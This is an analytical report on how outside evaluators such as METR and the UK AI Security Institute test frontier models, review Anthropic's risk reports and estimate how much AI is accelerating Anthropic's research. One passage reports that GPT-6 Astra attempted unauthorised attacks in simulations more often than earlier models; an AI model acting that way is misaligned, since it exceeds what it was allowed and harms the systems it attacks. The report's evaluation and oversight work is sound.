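The researchers also recorded the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to complete each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 AISI hacking tasks. This minimum grew roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If a one-hour task needs three million tokens, a limit of 32 million, the highest METR had used by November 2025, is enough for tasks of about 11 hours when the power is 1, or about 29 hours when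 it is 0.7. On longer tasks, an agent may fail for lack of tokens, whatever its ability.

No model AISI tested could complete a particular simulated network attack, estimated at 20 hours of expert work, with fewer than 30 million tokens. METR found modest gains beyond five million tokens for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its suite had few long tasks at the time and older models made less use of extra tokens. AISI's results are therefore consistent with METR's, but they are a good reason not to assume that five million tokens is enough for the models of 2026.

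Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to 14. It also made the growth trend among models from the past year about 60% steeper. At least for hacking, the token limit changes the doubling time as well as the horizons, unlike the assumptions that outside analysts varied in METR's data. AISI itself calls time horizons inexact predictors of performance.

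A developer with its own chips can run its models far longer than an outside tester could afford to, so a test with a low token limit could miss much of what those models can do inside the company. The effect would probably vary across AI research. AISI found that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming and mathematics, and may help less where feedback is slow or missing. More tokens would therefore help an agent speed up a training program, but might do little to improve its choice of research direction.

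### CAISI and Chinese models

Since becoming CAISI in 2025, the American institute has continued to test American models such as GPT-5.5 and has also evaluated Chinese ones. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

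The lag between open-weight and closed models matters for automated research because anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without the developer's safeguards. In a separate study that month, AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On METR's software tasks, which are closer to AI research than hacking is, AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were at most eight months behind.

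If open models lag by a similar amount in AI research, a capability that leads a company to tighten its security could be freely available within a year. But this is an extrapolation from hacking and ordinary software tasks. Open models may be further behind on long projects, which AISI suggested as a reason the gap was wider on METR's tasks than on a general index of benchmarks.

### Findings that stay private

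Much of what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) learns never becomes public. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that until December 2025 AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The institute also has a direct link to the prime minister through Jade Leung, whom the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists as both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

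There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. AISI argued in October 2024 that state evaluators can bring national security knowledge to their tests, and they could hardly use it freely if they had to publish everything. AISI also describes itself as a constructive partner to developers, who can use its feedback to fix weak safeguards before an attacker finds them. Developers give the institutes access voluntarily, and they may share more with an institute that is discreet than with one that criticises them publicly.

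The security argument for withholding results is much stronger for biology and hacking than for AI research. A detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could be dangerous, but an attacker would learn little from a score for fixing training runs. There is some reason to withhold details about unreleased models, since a thief might want to know which company's is best at research. But that is hardly a reason to withhold a brief conclusion about a model already on sale.

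AISI's recent publications also give some reason to doubt the argument about access. In spring 2026, AISI published cybersecurity results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, naming both models. It was still able to test GPT-6 Astra afterwards, and in September it reported that the model attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That finding must have been unwelcome to OpenAI. But a ruling that a company had crossed its own threshold could harm that company far more, and might well put access at risk.

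Private reporting also works only if somebody acts on it. The institutes cannot order a company to pause or tighten its security, and a developer has a commercial interest in disputing an unwelcome finding. Ministers could press the company or propose a law, but Parliament and the public can't judge how well ministers responded to a warning that was kept private.

When a developer announces that its model is below the threshold for automated research and the institutes publish nothing, readers can't tell whether the institutes tested the model and agreed, disagreed in private, or never looked into the question. METR's reports can be hedged and partly redacted, but readers at least learn that METR examined the model and roughly what it concluded.

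UK AISI has handled unpublished results better in biology. In their November 2024 report, US AISI and UK AISI said that UK AISI was not publishing its biology findings on the upgraded Sonnet, so the public knew that the findings existed. UK AISI could do the same for AI research automation without revealing any scores.

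## Reviewing a developer's own risk argument

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger, and an outside reviewer can judge that argument without running new tests. METR has twice reviewed the reports' sections on automated research. In May 2026 it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but found the evidence inadequate. In November it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought those models might already have crossed one of the company's thresholds.

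### Anthropic's argument in February 2026

Anthropic first covered automated research in its risk report of February 2026. It judged that Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report, could not fully automate research and development in any key field and was not very close to doing so. It used AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, such as energy, robotics and cyberwarfare, because it understands AI research best. Because the model lacked this ability, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe "very low", and said the rating would hold even if every AI developer had similar models and practices.

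Anthropic's automated tests gave this argument little support. On a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 problems on average. In an internal suite on improving machine-learning code, it reached or approached the maximum score on most tasks. In another internal suite, built partly from scaled-down versions of the company's own research projects, it scored 0.613. Under Anthropic's threshold, only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher.

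Anthropic also tracked its pace of progress by estimating how much more computing power its previous model would have needed to match the new one. By this measure, progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but the company had low confidence in the result.

That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tooling (the software around the model). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, a doubling.

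Asking about an entry-level researcher was a cautious choice, because a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace all the senior ones either. A firm "no" to the survey question would have been good evidence against full automation, but the survey did not produce one.

### How METR graded the argument

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies five claims as the main support for Anthropic's case. METR graded each claim on analytical rigour (whether the reasoning and evidence support it) and adequacy of information (whether Anthropic explained the evidence clearly). It separately stated whether it agreed with each claim, using any evidence it had from elsewhere.

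| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields, with AI research as the proxy | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
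| The same would be true if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |

As the table shows, METR accepted Anthropic's claims about the model's limits and about catastrophe but was uncertain about the step that connects them, so Anthropic had not proved its case. Without separate grades, a reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would naturally assume that the whole argument had been proved.

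A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but leaves the report's main conclusion standing. A "critical" issue is serious enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion, and METR found none. But under this definition, outside evidence can affect grades that are supposed to assess Anthropic's reasoning. METR wrote that without such evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic could not supply it. The grades are therefore more lenient than the February argument deserved on its own.

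These grades also come from the later of METR's two reviews. The original review assessed the report as METR received it, and the later one allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR advises readers to use the original review, in which it also found a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the survey.

### The survey of 16 staff

The lowest answer to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic would have reported the same result whether every employee put the chance of replacing junior researchers at 1% or at 45%. A 45% chance might still mean a much smaller chance of automating the whole laboratory, but nobody could tell from these answers whether that smaller chance was "very low". METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any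 percentage.

Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some misunderstanding is plausible because the question combined a job level, a deadline, a probability and an assumption about better tools.

But METR noted that Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk. Those who answered "unlikely" could also have misread the question, for instance by imagining a more senior researcher or ignoring the better tools. Since Anthropic didn't question them, the corrections could only make the model look less capable. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had seen summaries of the exchanges and had no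 reason to suspect strong pressure, so it rated the issue minor. That rating seems lenient, since the follow-ups turned a split of eleven to five into an apparently unanimous result.

The result was not unanimous, because one of the five never answered the question directly, even after Anthropic's messages. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it counted the missing answer as a "no". METR objected to this count in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and that one did not directly answer. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

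The form may have influenced the answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that it was a main input to ruling in or out ASL-4, one of Anthropic's tiers of safeguards (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). Employees therefore knew that a high answer might bring stricter rules. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could anchor people towards listing what the model lacked. It rated these problems minor and recommended neutral wording.

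Another small discrepancy made the published result sound stronger than the survey's actual result. Staff had considered only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic's report omitted the word "modest". A reader could therefore think that the staff's conclusion also applied to what the model might do after a large engineering effort.

METR also rated the small sample a minor issue. Even if Anthropic had picked fifteen staff at random and all had independently said "no", up to about 18% of the technical staff could have held the opposite view, at 95% confidence. Anthropic instead deliberately mixed people from general research channels with people in infrastructure and maintenance roles. Some of them had used earlier versions of the model rather than the final one.

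A larger sample would help less than in an opinion poll, because two people who had found a much better way to use Opus 4.6 would know more about its limits than a hundred colleagues who had not. Estimates of productivity gains as different as 30% and 700% suggest that staff had very different experiences of the model. METR asked Anthropic to describe what access the participants had and for how long, which would help readers decide whose answers to trust.

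### Why METR distrusts such surveys

Another of METR's significant objections was that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, a problem that better questions and more participants would not solve. METR based this objection on its randomised trial, published in July 2025, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

The trial had 16 participants, the same number as Anthropic's survey, but it timed them on 246 real tasks. The tasks were repairs and improvements to large open-source projects that the developers had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, so a consistent difference in working time between the two groups of tasks could reasonably be attributed to the tools.

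Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

The developers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but this error does not obviously count against Anthropic's conclusion. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, Opus 4.6 was less useful than they thought, and the risk was lower. The trial is stronger evidence that such answers are unreliable than that they underestimate AI's help.

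Anthropic's question was also harder than the one in the trial. METR asked its developers about work they had just finished, while Anthropic asked staff to forecast what other people might get out of a model after three months of work on its tools. Someone can know how a model helps with their work today and still have little idea what it could do with better tools. METR was especially sceptical that staff could judge this upper limit for a model they had hardly used.

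METR had already reported, in a February 2026 update, that newer models made developers materially faster, unlike those of early 2025. The earlier slowdown is therefore no guide to the tools Anthropic's staff were using. But METR's trials could no longer reliably measure the size of the improvement, and METR identified two causes.

Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and doesn't affect the other five, but the developer submits only the second five, the trial would show no effect. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

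Many developers had also started running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task stopped being a good measure of output. For example, a developer who gives agents three tasks that each take an hour by hand, and finishes them together after two hours, has saved an hour. But if a study recorded two hours for each task, AI would appear to have doubled the working time.

When METR criticised the survey, its own more rigorous method no longer worked well. Instead of asking Anthropic for a trial, it recommended that the company report indicators such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time and its spending on each input to AI research. These indicators don't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity.

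### Acceleration without full automation

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the February argument, because Anthropic inferred low risk from the model's inability to fully automate research. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Such systems would not fully automate research, but could still massively increase the rate of AI progress.

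The danger Anthropic describes could also arise without full automation. Anthropic worried about "extreme acceleration in AI progress" and about one country or group gaining a self-reinforcing lead. The same section discusses its recommendations for the industry, which cover AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded "in light of the above analysis" that its models did not reach that level, but most of the analysis concerned only full automation.

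The exception was Anthropic's tracking of its pace of progress. A steady pace is evidence that AI was not yet dramatically accelerating research, regardless of what staff thought of the model. But Anthropic called this work early-stage and had low confidence in it, so it could not support the conclusion on its own. This helps explain why METR was uncertain whether the lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

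A related weakness is that the argument uses AI research as a proxy for every other field. This works only if AI research is among the first dangerous fields that a model can automate. If a model could automate some branch of weapons research earlier, its failure at AI research would not be reassuring. METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the order, but wanted an explicit argument for it. Such an argument could draw on comparisons of models with human experts in several fields, trials of how much AI helps people in each, or the impressions of experts who have tried to automate their own work. For models with very limited capabilities, simple benchmark scores might be enough.

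METR did not investigate this itself, because it lacks expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Its agreement that the risk was very low "in any domain" is therefore much better supported for software and AI research than for biology.

### Why METR agreed anyway

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the original report, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. METR had measured a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and had early results from a coding benchmark called MirrorCode. By late April, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for over two months, and METR knew of no credible report that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

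Anthropic had also given METR information it did not share with the public. This included the survey questions, an internal review of the report, results of its monitoring for signs of acceleration, analyses of how staff used Opus 4.6 and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this was meaningful additional evidence of lower risk, but METR still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low.

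That outside evidence also has limits. METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was very imprecise, and METR's tasks involve little research judgement. The absence of public reports is good evidence when outsiders would hear about a success, but a laboratory that had greatly accelerated its own AI research would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. It would also have more computing power and better tools than most of the public. Months of uneventful public use are therefore weak evidence about whether AI research has accelerated inside Anthropic.

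The timing is a more basic problem. Anthropic had to judge the risk in February, before the months of public use that METR relied on. METR's agreement means that Anthropic probably reached the right answer, but a company that used the same reasoning for a more dangerous model could get it wrong and learn of its mistake only after release.

METR's review was slow for such a fast-moving field. METR received the additional material on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and finished both versions of the review on 27 April. METR said its conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had when the review came out in May.

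### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had to address acceleration directly, because one condition in the company's July threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's tests were again little help. Its clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software.

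The share of code that AI writes does not measure how fast research moves, so Anthropic had to estimate the overall speed-up. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company publicly described it as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was noticeably less certain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

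The "not yet" in the public sentence is true of Anthropic's best estimate, but it doesn't tell readers how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain the company was. If the uncertainty had been spread evenly around a figure just below two, the true value would have had an almost 50% chance of being above two. Anthropic leaned towards a lower value, so it put the chance lower, though still high enough to call plausible.

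The February survey had a similar defect. The strongest denial staff could give was a "less than 50%" chance that the model met the standard, but Anthropic reported that none of them believed it did. Both reports presented a judgment that the company had probably not crossed a threshold as a statement that it had not.

Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got a factor of 1.97. This factor is the present rate of progress divided by an earlier rate. At 1.97 times the earlier rate, a company makes a former year's progress in about 185 days, compared with 182.5 days at exactly twice the rate.

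No available method is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from a value slightly above two. METR's later estimate for October, based on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, was about 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The indicator's value of 1.97 therefore could not show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold of two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

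Anthropic had reason to lean towards the lower side, since 1.97 came from one indicator and the company thought its overall estimate was probably too high. But it could have published a sentence such as "our best estimate is slightly below two, and we may be above it", which would have given readers the main point without describing any research method.

### Whether the July models crossed the threshold

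In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

METR was in a much better position to judge than in the spring, because this review was part of a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, for which the company provided extensive internal data. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had worked only from the company's internal version of the August report.

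"Plausible" is weaker than "likely", and the threshold also depends on what caused the doubling, which was harder to establish for July than for October. Brinsa reports METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase by October 2026. July falls between those dates, so even a clear doubling that month might not have met the whole definition.

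Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. Anthropic's definition guards against this by using the fastest earlier rate as its baseline. A factor of 1.97 relative to an ordinary period would be smaller relative to the fastest one.

Anthropic was still reporting a lower figure after August. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That estimate is compatible with a twofold speed-up, so it does not refute METR, but it suggests that 1.97 was near the top of what Anthropic believed.

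By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position, warning in its filing to sell shares to the public that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it, but based this on METR's findings up to October. If the pace was still rising in the autumn, Anthropic could have been right about July even if Cotra was right about October.

Anthropic's published reply was conciliatory. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, wrote on X that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. He agreed that AI was making the research faster but found it "hard to say exactly how much", according to an Associated Press report quoted by Brinsa. His position is closer to the private version of the August report than to the public one, because uncertainty about the size of the speedup makes it hard to say that the research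 is not yet twice as fast.

METR and Anthropic were arguing about when Anthropic should start treating the threshold as crossed, not about whether the July models were about to cause a catastrophe. The threshold is an early warning, meant to prompt stronger precautions before the danger becomes high, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's policy calls for security work, record-keeping and fuller risk reports.

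Anthropic's policy can require an external review once a model is over the threshold. Anthropic concluded "not yet", so that requirement did not apply. The Next Web reported that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review either. METR's review went ahead because Anthropic agreed to it.

That review assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July but appeared 113 days later. METR estimated in November that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles in roughly that time. Anthropic's best models were therefore probably well ahead of the July models by the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed the threshold.

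## Measuring how much AI speeds up research inside a company

METR reviewed the July models as part of a larger investigation into how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI contributed to the pace. It published the results the same day, 5 November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have little besides benchmark scores to judge by.

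### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff. METR wanted to know whether the company's internal capabilities were growing faster than before, and if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI. Internal capabilities include those of models that Anthropic uses in its own research but has not released and may never release.

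METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also lists measurements from the two main stages of training (pretraining on large amounts of text, then reinforcement learning), Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds employee surveys to the list.

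METR chose the method, questioned the staff and interpreted the results, but it did not test the unreleased models itself. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to them, so the benchmark scores came from Anthropic, and any mistake in them would have carried over into METR's analysis.

One of the most useful pieces of information was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Public release dates can make progress seem to speed up when it hasn't. If a company keeps one model internal for four months and then releases the next one immediately, outsiders see two advances close together even though the company made them at its usual pace. Internal dates avoid this problem and also let METR include models that had no public release date.

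### Estimating the acceleration from AECI

METR's published estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index places models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model scores higher for doing well on benchmarks that most models do poorly on. A model doesn't need to have taken every test, so the index can compare models from different years even though the older tests have become too easy for the newer models. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal data to Epoch's public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

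To detect an acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time, chooses a date at which to split them, and fits a straight line to each part:

acceleration factor = points gained per year after the split / points gained per year before it

METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimates the later rate on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15.

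The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark might take a small improvement or a very large one, depending on how much harder the remaining tasks are. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This problem is worst for the newest models, because they score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

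All of these estimates are above one, so the benchmark data are better evidence that there is an acceleration than of how large it is. But a figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's confidence in a figure near two therefore depends a good deal on evidence that readers can't see.

METR chose to fit two straight lines, which give one average rate for the period before October 2025 and another for the year after it. If progress has been speeding up gradually, Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was higher than the average for that year. In its study of whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI considered several other shapes, including quadratic and exponential curves, and used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified a second line.

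A single large jump could also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's models had been gaining 15 points a year. If they then gained 29 points in one year, including a one-time gain of five from an unusually good model, the company could expect only 24 the next year. Mowshowitz thinks one jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace, could explain the results from the public models alone. The unreleased models are evidence against this explanation because they stayed on the faster trend. Mowshowitz says that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

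dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and agreed that a jump was not the whole explanation, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data quite well. The disagreement about past progress is modest, but it leads to a larger one about future progress, because a jump does not recur every year.

METR got a still lower factor, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.9 may be about right. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how well Anthropic's older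 models did on work that nobody had tuned any model for.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the team held this view. METR also considered the redacted evidence in reaching this judgement, and said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

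The result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has published estimates of AI's effect on research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that the result merely reflects METR's expectations.

The qualifier "well-specified" matters because benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and METR was uncertain how far progress on them carries over to broader work. If models have improved more slowly at judging which experiments are worth running, AECI would show little sign of it.

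### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A speedup in a company's research is evidence of research automation only if AI caused it. METR had to consider other causes, and it confidently ruled out one of them, faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train the models).

Growth in training compute contributes to progress, but it can explain an acceleration only if the growth itself sped up. If Anthropic had tripled its training compute every year both before and after October 2025, compute would have added the same amount to progress in each period. METR could check directly whether compute growth had sped up because it had Anthropic's internal figures, which outsiders don't have.

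Hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the speed-up. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took up to two days to code, and that with AI's help they now tested far more of their ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

METR thought AI's share of the acceleration had grown since late 2025, and put it at about 80% by October 2026. The estimate is subjective, and METR called it substantially uncertain. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace, so if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the additional 0.9. Without AI, the company's pace would still have risen to about 1.2.

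Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted material. The public has the estimate and a few remarks from interviews, but not the argument that connects them, so readers can check that 80% is arithmetically possible but cannot tell whether 50% would have been a better guess.

METR found that AI working alone could not yet make a major difference to the stages of training that matter most, although researchers reported "signs of life". Anthropic's acceleration therefore came mostly from people getting more done with AI. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for neglecting the possibility that research might accelerate long before anyone had fully automated it.

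nostalgebraist makes the best public case for a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. On Epoch's public index, the best models in the industry started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. The change came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company's pace of improvement seems to have doubled once, but at different times. nostalgebraist therefore asks why large-scale reinforcement learning should not also explain Anthropic's doubling, a year later.

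Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much. This explanation would also help account for METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since their earlier period already includes OpenAI's faster progress. And it fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first.

METR would have to argue that something changed between late 2025 and October 2026, so that AI now sustains a pace that other factors started. The public data can't confirm this. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's progress also followed a roughly straight line after it sped up, so a burst of progress from a new training method doesn't necessarily fade within a year. A second increase in Anthropic's pace would be much better evidence for METR's view than another year on the same straight line, which would fit both explanations.

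### From faster progress to faster researchers

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra's rough estimate, which allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, was an uplift of 4 to 9 times at first and perhaps 10 by now. The calculation has two parts:

P = s × A + (1 − s)

A = U^w

P is the pace of overall progress compared with the past, and A is the pace of algorithmic progress alone. s is the share of past progress that came from better algorithms. The rest came from growth in training compute, which continues at its old rate. U is researcher uplift. The weight w is how much labour matters in finding better algorithms, compared with computing power for experiments. The second formula holds that computing power fixed.

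Overall progress doubles when P is 2, and the first formula then gives A = 1 + 1/s. If growth in compute supplied a third of past progress, s is two thirds and algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. If compute supplied half, they must improve three times as fast. If labour and experiments are weighted equally, w is a half and the uplift is the square of A, or about 6.3 in the first case and 9 in the second.

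The weight of labour matters most, as the table shows. The table's first three weights come from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote after Anthropic released the system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Redwood Research considers 0.55 the best guess and the other two somewhat plausible.

| Weight of labour in algorithmic research | Uplift needed to double progress if compute growth supplied a third of it | Uplift needed if compute growth supplied half |
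|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 6.3 times | 9 times |

Anthropic's April estimate of the uplift needed to double overall progress was close to the most demanding figure in the table. The Mythos Preview system card reported a fourfold productivity gain, based on a staff survey, and said that doubling progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40-fold. Redwood Research was very sceptical. On its preferred weights, a 40-fold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic could only be right if labour mattered much less to progress than Redwood Research believes.

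METR's findings cast further doubt on Anthropic's April estimate. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold uplift, and AI had nearly doubled progress by October, AI would have to have made Anthropic's staff almost 40 times faster. In informal Slack polls that month, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the true figure is probably lower because people tend to overestimate such gains. Either doubling progress takes much less uplift than Anthropic estimated in April, or AI contributed less than METR thinks.

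Redwood Research objected even more strongly to the fourfold figure, because Anthropic had not explained what it meant. Taken literally, it could mean that Anthropic would be equally productive without AI if every employee did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The formulas require this meaning of researcher uplift. But an employee might have meant only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim, because people with AI take on many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

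Participants in a METR survey (2026) reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. They estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR had tentative reasons to doubt even these answers. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed, a fourfold answer might correspond to only about a twofold increase in value.

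Redwood Research's best guess for Mythos Preview was lower still, at about 1.55, and it thought the estimates of Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail were closer to 1.5 than to 4. Redwood had low confidence in its own number and asked Anthropic to publish the survey questions and define its terms.

In a July 2026 note, Kwa tried to estimate the uplift from AI using code output instead of surveys. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI gave no help with the rest. If coding and other work contribute equally to research, the uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

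Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. When they are hard to substitute, extra code is worth less, but AI must also be saving a great deal of coding time for people to have written eight times as much code while shifting their time to other work. These two effects almost cancel out at an eightfold increase.

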